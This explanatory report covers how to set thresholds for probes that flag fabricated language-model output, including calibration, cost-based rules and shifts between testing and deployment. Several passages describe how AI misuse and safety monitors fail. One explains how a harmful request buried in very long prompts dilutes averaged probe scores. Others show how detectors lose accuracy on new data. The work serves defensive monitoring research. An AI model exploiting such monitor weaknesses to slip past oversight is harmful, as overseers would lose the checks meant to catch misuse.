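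The model version and the test also matter. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 9.6% of its claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025). Aigazine gives about 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. Reasoning may explain part of the gap between the two GPT-5 figures, but they may also come from different sets of prompts. The probe's precision would be 43% at an error rate of 9.6% and 7% at 1.1%.

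The available figures for the newest models do not measure ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the model on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model, and OpenAI warns that error rates there should be much higher than in production. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience v1.1, a benchmark of factual questions. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. A demanding benchmark therefore no longer guarantees a high rate, but a model can also keep its rate down by declining questions it might get wrong.

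Rates below 1% are also hard to measure. OpenAI used an AI model with web access to grade the claims. If this grader wrongly marked just 0.4% of correct claims as false, those mistakes would account for half of a measured rate of 0.8%. Obeso and colleagues audited another AI labeler with web search, and it made this mistake much more often than that. OpenAI's grader may be far more accurate, but the true base rate could still easily be half the published one, which would roughly halve the precision.

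A legal research tool that often produces obscure citations may have a much higher base rate than a general chatbot, so an operator can't rely on a published average. The operator can estimate the tool's own rate by checking a random sample of outputs by hand, including outputs that the detector did not flag. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 1,000 details would contain only about ten fabrications, so the estimate would be rough.

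### Why a better model makes each flag less trustworthy

When a model improves and its detector does not, the detector has fewer fabrications to catch and slightly more correct details to flag by mistake. Aigazine reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking made incorrect claims in about 1.5% of cases and its successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, in 0.8%. The table shows the effect of applying the same hypothetical probe, with 72% recall and 10% false positives, to 10,000 claims from each model.

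| | 1.5% of claims wrong | 0.8% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 150 | 80 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 108 | 58 |
| Correct claims flagged | 985 | 992 |
| Precision | 9.9% | 5.5% |
| Share of unflagged claims that are wrong | 0.47% | 0.25% |

The better model produces almost as many flags as its predecessor, about 1,050 instead of 1,093, so reviewers would do nearly the same amount of work and find about half as many errors. Each flag is less likely to be right, but the user is still better off because both the whole answer and its unflagged parts are more reliable.

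To keep precision at 9.9% with the better model, the probe's likelihood ratio would have to rise from 7.2 to about 13.6. At the same recall, that means cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 5.3%. Developers would normally train a new probe for a new model, and the new probe might reach that rate if the model's activations separate true and false statements more clearly. But the better model's remaining errors may be the subtle ones, which a probe is more likely to miss.

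A flag with low precision can still be useful. With the better model, a flagged claim is about seven times as likely to be wrong as an average claim. That could justify a quick search, but deleting every flagged claim would remove about 17 correct claims for each wrong one.

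## Where should the threshold sit, and how should it move with the stakes?

The threshold should sit where passing an answer to the user and interfering with it have the same expected loss. If a fabrication would do little harm, the system can act only on the scores that most strongly suggest one, but if it could do serious harm, even a 1% chance of fabrication may justify a check.

### The rule for two actions

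Suppose the system can either pass an answer or intervene, for instance by withholding it. Let p be the probability that the answer is fabricated, C_FN the cost of passing a fabrication (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of disturbing a correct answer (a false positive). Passing has an expected cost of p·C_FN, and intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_FP. Intervening is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

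If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If passing a fabrication is nine times as bad as interrupting a correct answer, the threshold is 0.1, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01. Only the ratio matters, so an operator can ask how many needless interruptions would be as bad as one missed fabrication, without measuring the harm of either one separately.

C_FN is the harm that intervening would avoid, which may be less than the full harm of the error. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) studies software that sends IT support tickets to departments. It assigns a cost of 0 to a correct routing, 5 to a wrong one and 1 to having a person sort the ticket. Giving a person a ticket that the software would have misrouted therefore saves 5 - 1 = 4. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the software should route a ticket itself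 only when it is at least 80% likely to be right.

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits this cost-based approach to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper covered pattern-recognition systems that can reject an uncertain input instead of classifying it. Researchers still call the threshold Chow's rule. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the general principle of estimating the probabilities and choosing the option with the lowest expected cost.

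A system that knows only whether a detail was flagged can use the detector's precision as p. At a 5% base rate, the best probe from Obeso and colleagues raises 36 correct flags and 95 false ones per 1,000 details, so acting on its flags is worthwhile only if a missed fabrication is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a false alarm (95/36). Of the 869 unflagged details, 14 are fabrications and 855 are correct, so the system should intervene on the unflagged details too if a missed fabrication is more than about 61 times as harmful (855/14). The flag affects the decision only when the ratio of harms is between 2.6 and 61.

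### The matching point on the ROC curve

An ROC curve plots a detector's recall (TPR) against its false-positive rate (FPR) as the threshold moves. With a base rate of π, the expected cost per output is

π·(1 − TPR)·C_FN + (1 − π)·FPR·C_FP

All operating points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with the slope

((1 − π)/π)·(C_FP/C_FN)

On a smooth curve that flattens as it rises, the best operating point is where the curve has this slope. Until that point, lowering the threshold adds enough recall to justify the increase in the false-positive rate.

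*On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connects this method to a generalization of Chow's rule through the slope of the ROC curve, which at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio for that exact score. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output scoring exactly at the best threshold is fabricated are therefore C_FP/C_FN.

With a 5% base rate and a miss treated as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the required slope is 19/9, or about 2.1. If the base rate falls to 1%, the slope rises to 11, and the best operating point has fewer false alarms and lower recall. The threshold on p stays at 0.1 because it depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, but when fabrications are rarer, an output needs a more extreme detector score to reach a 10% probability of being fabricated.

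### Choosing among several actions

Most systems can do more than answer or abstain, so the same comparison has to cover every available response. The following example uses invented penalties. L is the harm from an uncaught error, in arbitrary units, and p is the probability that the answer contains an error.

| Action | Fixed cost | Share of the expected harm that remains | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
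| Answer unchanged | 0 | 100% | Lp |
| Hedge | 2 | 60% | 2 + 0.6Lp |
| Retrieve evidence | 5 | 30% | 5 + 0.3Lp |
| Ask a person | 20 | 5% | 20 + 0.05Lp |
| Abstain | 25 | 0% | 25 |

The best action changes where two neighboring options have the same expected loss. For answering and hedging, this happens when Lp = 2 + 0.6Lp, so hedging is better once Lp passes 5. Retrieval becomes better than hedging when Lp passes 10, escalating to a person becomes better than retrieval at 60, and abstaining becomes better than escalating at 100. Dividing these numbers by L gives the cut-offs for p.

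| Cheapest action | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unchanged | p below 0.5 | p below 0.05 | p below 0.005 |
| Hedge | p above 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.005 to 0.01 |
| Retrieve evidence | never | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Ask a person | never | above 0.60 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Abstain | never | never | above 0.10 |

The right response to a flag with 27% precision therefore depends on the level of harm, L. The system should ignore the flag at L = 10, search for evidence at L = 100, and abstain at L = 1,000. About 1.6% of the unflagged details are also fabricated, so at L = 1,000 the system should search for evidence on those too.

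Abstention is also less attractive when the system has more responses available. If it could only answer or abstain, at L = 100 it would abstain whenever p exceeded 0.25. For the flagged detail, abstaining would carry an expected loss of 25, compared with about 13 for retrieval.

The results depend on how well each action works. If readers ignored most marks of doubt and hedging left 95% of the harm, hedging would never have the lowest expected loss, and the system would go straight from answering to retrieval once Lp passed about 7. The fixed loss for abstaining is also a simplification, because withholding a false answer harms the user less than withholding a true one. If abstaining carried a loss of 25 only when the answer was correct, its expected loss would be 25(1 − p). At L = 100 the system would then abstain above p = 0.36 and never ask a person.

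### Turning scores into probabilities

These cut-offs apply to the probability of fabrication, but a detector outputs a score. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.1 will get the wrong policy if half of the answers that score 0.1 are false.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found gaps of about that size when it tested six detectors on 600 answers from four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The detectors worked from generated text, not activations. Cherif measured their calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups outputs by score and averages the differences between each group's average score and its actual error rate.

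Semantic entropy was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.083, but its AUC was only 0.527, barely better than guessing. That AUC overstates its performance, because Cherif reversed the scores after finding that they ranked outputs backwards. Self-consistency, which measures agreement between repeated answers, ranked outputs better, with an AUC of 0.638, but its ECE was 0.372. Most of its scores fell between 0.05 and 0.20, where actual error rates were 39% to 69%. A system that treated those scores as probabilities and intervened only above 0.2 would pass many false answers.

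A perfectly calibrated detector can still be useless for choosing which outputs to check, for example if it gives every output a score equal to the base rate.

To correct the scores, developers need a set of outputs whose correctness they know. One common method, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the error rate observed among similar scores, without ever mapping a higher score to a lower probability. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, used it on a classifier for AI agents that query a hospital database. The classifier reads the agent's reasoning, queries and results and estimates the chance that the answer is correct. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 44% of answers had raw scores above 0.9, but only 71% of those were correct. After calibration, new answers scored between 0.7 and 0.8 were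 correct 77.7% of the time.

Calibration cannot add information that the scores lack. In one of Gupta's tests, GPT-4o-mini reported a confidence of 1.0 for every ticket and was right on 45.9% of them. Isotonic regression changed every score to 0.48, which is much closer to the model's actual accuracy, but the AUC stayed at 0.5.

Scores calibrated on a test set also depend on that set's base rate. If half of the test answers were fabricated, a calibrated score of 0.8 means the odds of fabrication are 4 to 1. If only 5% of answers are fabricated in deployment, the prior odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. The same score then means odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%, if the detector otherwise behaves as it did in the test.

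*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. An operator can instead try several thresholds on labeled data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Gupta did this with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The formula called for routing at a confidence of 0.80 or more, but a threshold of 0.60 lowered the average cost per test ticket from 0.556 to 0.472. The classifier was underconfident, since Gupta's figures imply that tickets scored between 0.6 and 0.7 were routed correctly about 85% of the time.

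### What happened when researchers applied the rule

Song and colleagues tested Chow's rule at three levels of stakes. A correct answer scores one point, withholding an answer to a question that the database can answer scores zero, and a wrong answer loses 1, 4 or 9 points. Under the rule, the model should answer only if its probability of being correct is at least 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9, respectively. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on 2,101 new questions.

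| Penalty for a wrong answer | Required probability of being correct | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 84% | 48% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 17% | 86% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3% | 95% |

Average accuracy is higher than the required probability at every level because the requirement is a minimum for each answer. The 95% figure comes from only about 60 answers. A language model judged correctness and disagreed with human raters on 26% of a sample of the harder cases, so the true accuracies are less certain than they appear in the table.

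The rule worked as intended, but at high stakes the system withheld almost every answer. With the stronger GPT-4o as the agent, only three answers had a calibrated probability above 0.9. At a penalty of 9, GPT-4o averaged −3.02 points per question without the monitor and +0.03 with it. Refusing every question would also average +0.03, because refusals earn points only on the few questions that the database cannot answer. A higher threshold prevents harm, but the system will still give few reliable answers if the agent rarely produces them or the monitor can't identify them.

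*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to scores computed from a model's activations. The simplest version averages the hidden states at one layer over all the tokens of an answer. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses that average and the model's own token probabilities to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. The system trusts the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold set by the relative value of trusting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones. In the notation above, that threshold is C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN), which is Chow's rule written in terms of correctness.

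They also propose a measure called EURO to test whether the estimates lead to good decisions. Let u be the trust threshold, so that higher stakes mean a higher u. Then

EURO = [(1 − u)·(correct answers trusted) + u·(incorrect answers rejected)] / [(1 − u)·(all correct answers) + u·(all incorrect answers)]

A perfect estimator scores 1, and one that always makes the wrong choice scores 0. The overall EURO score is the average over all values of u. For a model that is right half the time, an estimator that always reports 0.5 has no calibration error but an overall EURO score of only 0.75. The baseline for a useful estimator is therefore well above zero.

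The group tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, calls to software tools, and short summaries of scientific papers. The table gives the overall EURO scores. The recalibrated baseline adjusts the model's own confidence to match its past accuracy, and the ACUTE figures use activations from the last third of the layers.

| Task | Model's own confidence | Recalibrated confidence | ACUTE |
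|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Tool calls | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Summaries | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

On tool calls, recalibrated confidence had a lower calibration error than ACUTE (0.02 versus 0.07), but it led to worse decisions because most of its estimates were close to the average accuracy. In the highest third of stakes, ACUTE raised the score from 0.82 to 0.88 on tool calls and from 0.74 to 0.80 on multiple choice. On summaries, all three methods scored 0.92 at high stakes.

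These results show that activations can improve decisions as well as rankings, but the tasks are quite different from catching invented citations. For example, a summary counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference summary. The group also reported the best-performing layer in each third of the model, which may make the method look slightly better than if the layer had been fixed in advance. The policy had only two actions, trusting an answer or rejecting it.

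### The weights behind Google's misuse probes

Companies rarely publish the weights they assign to different errors. Kramár and colleagues do so for probes that detect when users ask Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks. The researchers consider occasional false alarms acceptable in the last group, which includes questions about how a past security breach happened.

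These weights apply to error rates, not individual errors, so they don't imply that blocking an ordinary request is ten times worse than helping an attacker. The researchers explain the weights by the rarity of real attacks (they wrote "true negatives are very rare", apparently a slip). Because attacks are rare, a 1% error rate means far more errors among ordinary requests than among attacks. In the expected-cost formula, the false-positive rate is weighted by (1 − π)·C_FP and the miss rate by π·C_FN. The ratio of these weights, here 50/5 = 10, is the slope on the ROC curve.

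We can therefore work out how heavily a single error counts if we know the base rate. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. A ratio of 10 then implies that missing an attack is about 1,000 times as bad as blocking an ordinary request. Fabrications are much more common than that. If 1% of claims were fabricated, the same weights would imply that missing a fabrication is only about ten times as bad as a false alarm, so using Google's weights for fabrication would not preserve Google's priorities.

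Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after finding that the miss rates were extremely high. They did not derive the weights from measured harm. For the probe design they chose for further experiments, the change lowered the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised the false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the change would catch about eight more attacks per million requests and add about 4,900 false alarms, or roughly 600 for each additional attack caught. People may find it easier to judge a trade like that than to say in the abstract how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm.

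### When nobody knows the costs

An obvious objection to this approach is that nobody can say how much harm a false citation will do. It may go unnoticed, or it may lead to a court sanction. A threshold calculated from guesses about that harm can look scientific even though it is arbitrary.

Any threshold implies a cost ratio, even if no one has written it down. A rough estimate of that ratio is often good enough, because the expected cost changes slowly near the best threshold. In Gupta's main test, routing every ticket cost 0.763 per ticket, while the best threshold, 0.60, cost 0.472. Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.70 cost 0.510 and 0.494, so missing the best threshold by 0.10 gave up only a small part of the benefit.

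Gupta then varied the assumed costs across 16 combinations, with human sorting costing between 0.5 and 2 and a wrong routing between 2 and 20. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.22 to 0.88, so they depended heavily on the costs. In 14 combinations, the policy still did better on new tickets than both routing everything and sending everything to a person. It made no difference in one case, where a wrong routing cost no more than human sorting, and did 0.2% worse in another. Drummond and Holte (2005) discuss evaluating classifiers this way, over a range of possible costs instead of a single guess.

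The operator can also set an error budget by deciding how many mistakes of one kind are tolerable and then making the other kind as rare as possible. Besides the check on finished answers, Song and colleagues' system has a gate that stops the agent when a question seems unanswerable. They set the gate to stop as many questions as possible while wrongly stopping no more than 0.5% of the answerable ones in the calibration data. Staff time can also determine the budget. If reviewers can check 100 flagged claims a day, the system can send them the 100 with the highest scores, which works if the scores rank claims well, even if they aren't calibrated.

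A cap on the false-positive rate still sets a trade-off between false alarms and missed fabrications, though indirectly. Before deployment, the operator can use the base rate to calculate how many false alarms the cap allows for each fabrication caught, and judge whether the cap is reasonable.

The harm from an error also varies. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, describes joint work with Zadrozny that estimates this harm for each example, along with the probability of error. A wrong page number in a genuine citation and an entirely invented case may be equally likely, but they should have different thresholds because the invented case does more harm.

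These costs also often fall on different people. A missed fabrication mainly hurts the user, or someone further away, such as the user's client. The operator pays for searches and reviewers, and may lose customers who dislike refusals. An operator that counts only its own expenses will tend to set the threshold too high, because most of C_FN falls on other people. False alarms can also cost more than the average price per check, because reviewers have limited attention.

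### How a system can recognize high stakes

Sometimes the operator knows the stakes in advance. A tool that drafts court filings can use a strict threshold throughout, and a medical tool can treat every dosage as high-stakes. A general chatbot has to estimate the stakes from the conversation.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, which they define as those where the model's actions or outputs could lead to substantial real-world consequences. GPT-4o wrote and labeled the training examples, and the probes read activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. Their most effective design gives more weight to tokens that seem more relevant, so a few important words can count more than the rest. They tested the probes on six datasets that included medical notes, conversations about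 mental health and attempts to elicit harmful answers.

The probes' mean AUC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models used as classifiers, and they used about a millionth of the compute. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The group concludes that neither is good enough to use alone where a false alarm directly affects the user. A much higher false-positive rate is acceptable if a false alarm only triggers further analysis.

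Ordinary use would probably be harder than these tests. The researchers removed examples with ambiguous stakes and balanced the rest so that half were high-stakes. GPT-4o also supplied the test labels, so a probe could do well by learning GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes. In manual tests, the probe classified a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but changed its answer when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes and responsible-sounding language could cause the probe to miss serious requests. Adding as few as 32 labeled examples from the probe's intended setting improved its performance.

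The probe's target is also broader than a fabrication policy needs. A request for help with money laundering is high-stakes by the group's definition, but the danger is a correct answer, and invented instructions might do less harm. For a fabrication threshold, L should measure the damage from a false answer, so the training labels would have to rate that damage specifically.

In the five-action example, expected costs are linear in L, so the system can use the average L given what it knows instead of classifying each query as high or low stakes. This holds as long as fabrication is no more likely in high-stakes cases than in the others. Suppose 5% of queries have L = 1,000 and the rest have L = 10. If the stakes probe has 43% recall and a 1% false positive rate, about 69% of the queries it flags are high-stakes, and the average L across all flagged queries is nearly 700. The system should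 then answer a flagged query unchanged only if p is below about 0.007.

Because the probe misses more than half of the serious cases, about 3% of unflagged queries are high-stakes, which raises their average L to about 39. The cut-off for answering unchanged is then p = 0.13, much stricter than the 0.5 that would apply if every unflagged query were harmless. A weak stakes detector is still useful, but the system needs a stricter cut-off for the queries the detector doesn't flag.

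Once the system has an estimate of the stakes, code outside the model should apply the threshold, because telling the model in its prompt how confident it must be is less reliable. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test by Kumaran et al. in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated confidence threshold was only 10%.

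## Does a threshold set in testing still hold in use?

A threshold set in testing often doesn't hold in use. In one set of tests, thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged up to 30% of harmless prompts written by real users. An operator can correct this error by choosing a new threshold on representative data. But no threshold helps if the detector can no longer distinguish fabricated answers from correct ones. This has happened when researchers moved hallucination detectors from one dataset to another.

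### What can change between testing and use

Suppose a probe has 72% recall and a 10% false-positive rate in testing, where 5% of details are fabricated. The table uses invented figures to show what might happen after launch if the threshold stays the same.

| Change after launch | Recall | False-positive rate | Base rate | Precision | What a new threshold can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 10% | 5% | 27% | Nothing needed |
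| All scores rise | 85% | 25% | 5% | 15% | Restore the original recall and false-positive rate |
| The probe ranks details less well | 30% | 20% | 5% | 7% | Reduce false alarms, but only by lowering recall further |
| Fabrications become rarer | 72% | 10% | 1% | 7% | Suit the new base rate, with fewer false alarms and lower recall |

If all the scores rise by the same amount, fabrications still score higher than correct details, so raising the threshold by that amount restores the detector's earlier performance. If the ranking gets worse, the scores of fabricated and correct details overlap more, and the operator needs a better detector. If only the base rate changes, the detector works as well as before, but the probability that a flagged detail is fabricated changes.

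Precision falls to 7% in both of the last two rows, but only one of those cases requires a new detector, so precision alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

### When the ranking breaks down

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained or tuned five internal detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset of language model answers based on supplied material, with human annotations marking anything the material does not support. They then tested the detectors on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The table gives AUCs for Llama-2-7B.

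| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA, an earlier hidden-state classifier | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP, which compares the model's use of the source with its use of stored knowledge | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on sparse-autoencoder features, a re-encoding of the activations | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest on activations | 0.70 | 0.50 |

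The SQuAD scores are all close to guessing, so almost any threshold there would flag similar shares of correct and fabricated answers.

Differences between the dataset's three tasks inflated the RAGTruth scores, however. One task asks for a description of a business based on structured data, and 86% of Llama-2-7B's answers to it contained hallucinations, compared with about half on the other two. A rule that flagged every answer to this task and nothing else had an AUC of 0.71. A linear probe could also identify the task perfectly from the activations, so a detector could score well on RAGTruth by recognizing the type of request. Within single tasks, logistic regression had AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.69. Even from this fairer starting point, the fall to 0.51 removes nearly all of the detector's skill.

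Differences in labeling may explain some of the loss, since a language model judged the SQuAD answers and people judged those in RAGTruth. But detectors also transferred poorly between tasks within RAGTruth, where logistic regression had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it had trained on and 0.45 to 0.56 on the others.

Later studies found similar problems. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third, and neither their own probe design nor a standard linear probe transferred reliably. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that detectors trained in one domain did not generalize to others. In *PARALLAX* (2026), a re-test of published detectors, only SAPLMA and a newer method, DRIFT, consistently beat chance on two benchmarks. Every method was close to chance on a set of legal texts, which is discouraging for detecting invented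 court cases.

*Grounding Probes* reports more hopeful results. Its probes were also trained on RAGTruth, but on a second dataset, HaluEval, they reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries, all well above chance. The probes' design may explain part of the difference from Dubanowska and colleagues' result. Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probe read only the last token, while these probes averaged over the whole response. *Grounding Probes* found that averaging worked much better than reading a single token. HaluEval may also be an easier test than SQuAD. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on long factual answers also performed well on medical answers, so poor transfer isn't inevitable, but an operator can't assume good transfer without testing.

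### When the scores shift

Even a detector that still ranks cases well can give far too many false alarms at its old threshold. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a detector for whether a model is complying with a request by moving it between 20 domains. The AUC was at least 0.79 in all 380 pairings. But a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate in one domain gave a median rate of 7% in the others, and about 26% or more in the worst 5% of pairings.

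In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether thresholds held on real users' prompts. They set thresholds with a target false-positive rate of 5%, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then ran four internal detectors on each of four language models, using ordinary prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 15 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, and reached 30.4% in the worst case. These detectors look for misuse, so the exact rates don't apply to fabrication, but operators set the threshold in the same way.

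The group also set thresholds on some real prompts from ToxicChat and tested them on others. The table compares the two approaches for a linear probe.

| Model | False positives, curated threshold | False positives, real-user threshold | Misuse caught, curated threshold | Misuse caught, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 4.0% | 95% | 71% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 3.0% | 88% | 68% |
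| Mistral | 16.6% | 2.8% | 77% | 51% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | about 5% | 77% | 40% |

Resetting the threshold brought false alarms back under control, but the probe then caught much less misuse. The high recall in the fourth column came from flagging about 2.5 to 4 times as many harmless prompts as intended. With a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 42% of misuse on average.

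A threshold set on 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance alone would rarely push the false-positive rate above about 9%, and most combinations exceeded that. The rates were also high because the linear probe was trained partly on other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless prompts. It therefore gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for other prompts. Developers of fabrication probes could make the same mistake if they train a probe and set its threshold on questions from the same benchmark.

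A detector can have the intended false-alarm rate and still miss most of the cases it should catch. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), thresholds set on unrelated prompts gave false-alarm rates of 27% to 31%, and resetting them on safe prompts of the same kind as those being tested brought the rates to about 5%. Resetting a threshold this way would correct the false-alarm rate even if the detector's scores were random. At the reset thresholds, recall ranged from 6% to 86%, depending on the detector.

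Resetting a threshold takes more work for fabrication than for misuse. Nearly all ordinary traffic is free of misuse, so an operator can flag the highest-scoring 5% of unlabeled prompts and get a false-positive rate close to 5%. But if 5% of details are fabricated, the highest-scoring 5% of details could be mostly fabricated or mostly correct, and someone has to check the answers to find out which.

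### Why long text causes opposite errors

Prompt length alone can make a threshold fail. Kramár and colleagues trained misuse probes for Gemini on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. These long prompts were mostly code, and some had a harmful request inserted.

| How the probe combines token scores | Harmful long prompts missed | Benign long prompts flagged |
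|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99% | 0.5% |
| Maximum, with 20 sets of scores | 0% | 82% |
| Maximum, after training with weighted averages | 0% | 44% |
| Maximum, with the standard number of sets | 0.4% | 8% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 3% | 1.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a whole prompt dilutes a short signal. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request score 10, all the other tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 500 tokens the average is 0.1, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

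Taking the maximum avoids dilution, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a 500-token prompt has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The two worst maximum-based probes flagged only 1% to 2% of short benign prompts, so tests on short prompts would not have revealed the problem.

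Averaging scores over a sliding window of 10 tokens works better because one stray high score has less effect, while a harmful sentence still fills most of a window. The version in the table also gives more weight to relevant tokens. Training on long prompts also worked for another type of probe, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

A separate threshold for long text might reduce false alarms from the maximum score, but it would help little if averaging has already hidden the signal. Fabrication probes could have the same problem, since one invented case in a 50-page brief would barely change the brief's average score. *Grounding Probes* uses such an average and did not test long inputs.

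### Setting a threshold to meet a risk limit

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold on held-out data so that an error rate stays below a chosen limit. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use a version for systems that can answer or abstain:

1. Choose a limit α on the error rate among the answers given, such as 10%, and a tolerated chance δ of exceeding it, such as 5%.
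2. Collect labeled questions that resemble future ones and that nobody used to train the detector.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the answers that would pass and the errors among them. From these counts, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, at a confidence level of 1 − δ.
4. Use the threshold that lets the most answers through while keeping this upper bound at or below α. If there is none, abstain on everything.

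Suppose a strict threshold passes 200 answers, 12 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 6% and its upper bound is about 9.6%, which is below the limit, so the threshold qualifies. A looser threshold passes 250 answers, 20 of them wrong. Its observed error rate of 8% is also below the limit, but the upper bound of about 11.4% is above it, so the threshold fails.

Small samples can't support strict limits. Even if none of the n answers is wrong, the upper bound is low enough only when

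n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, a 10% limit needs at least 29 answers, a 5% limit needs 59 and a 1% limit needs 299.

The same calculation can cap the false-positive rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies it to probes that predict failures and unsafe actions by AI agents. One setting had only 23 safe cases, too few for even a 10% cap, so the procedure set no threshold. Another had 100 safe cases, enough to set one, but thresholds meant to keep the false-positive rate under 10% gave rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 0.2% of the time, so the calibration and test cases must have differed in some way. In the same setting, a probe with an AUC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the threshold for a 5% cap.

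These methods assume exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. This holds if all the cases are drawn at random from the same stream, but it may fail if the threshold is calibrated on last year's questions and used on this year's. Gao adds that a limit with a stated confidence level, like the one above, needs independent cases. Fifty details from one answer give much less information than fifty from different answers.

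Even in tests without deliberate shift, Salem and colleagues' basic method exceeded the 10% error limit in 9% to 11% of trials, more than the 5% they had allowed. They attribute this to small calibration sets. The procedure also chooses among 100 thresholds, so one may look safe by luck. The error rate measured on the test questions is noisy too.

Changing the prompt did more damage. Asking Qwen3-4B to reason before answering, while keeping the old threshold, raised the error rate among its answers from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

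Labeling errors can make the threshold too strict or too loose. When the group flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 57%, because most answers were correct and so most flips marked correct answers as wrong. A labeler that overlooks fabrications would make the system seem more accurate than it is, and the threshold would let too many answers through.

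Most of these tests used token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. When a linear probe was used instead, the system answered only 5% of questions. The group attributes this to poor calibration, but this procedure uses only the order of the scores, so the probe must have ranked too many wrong answers among the most likely to be right.

### Separate limits for separate groups

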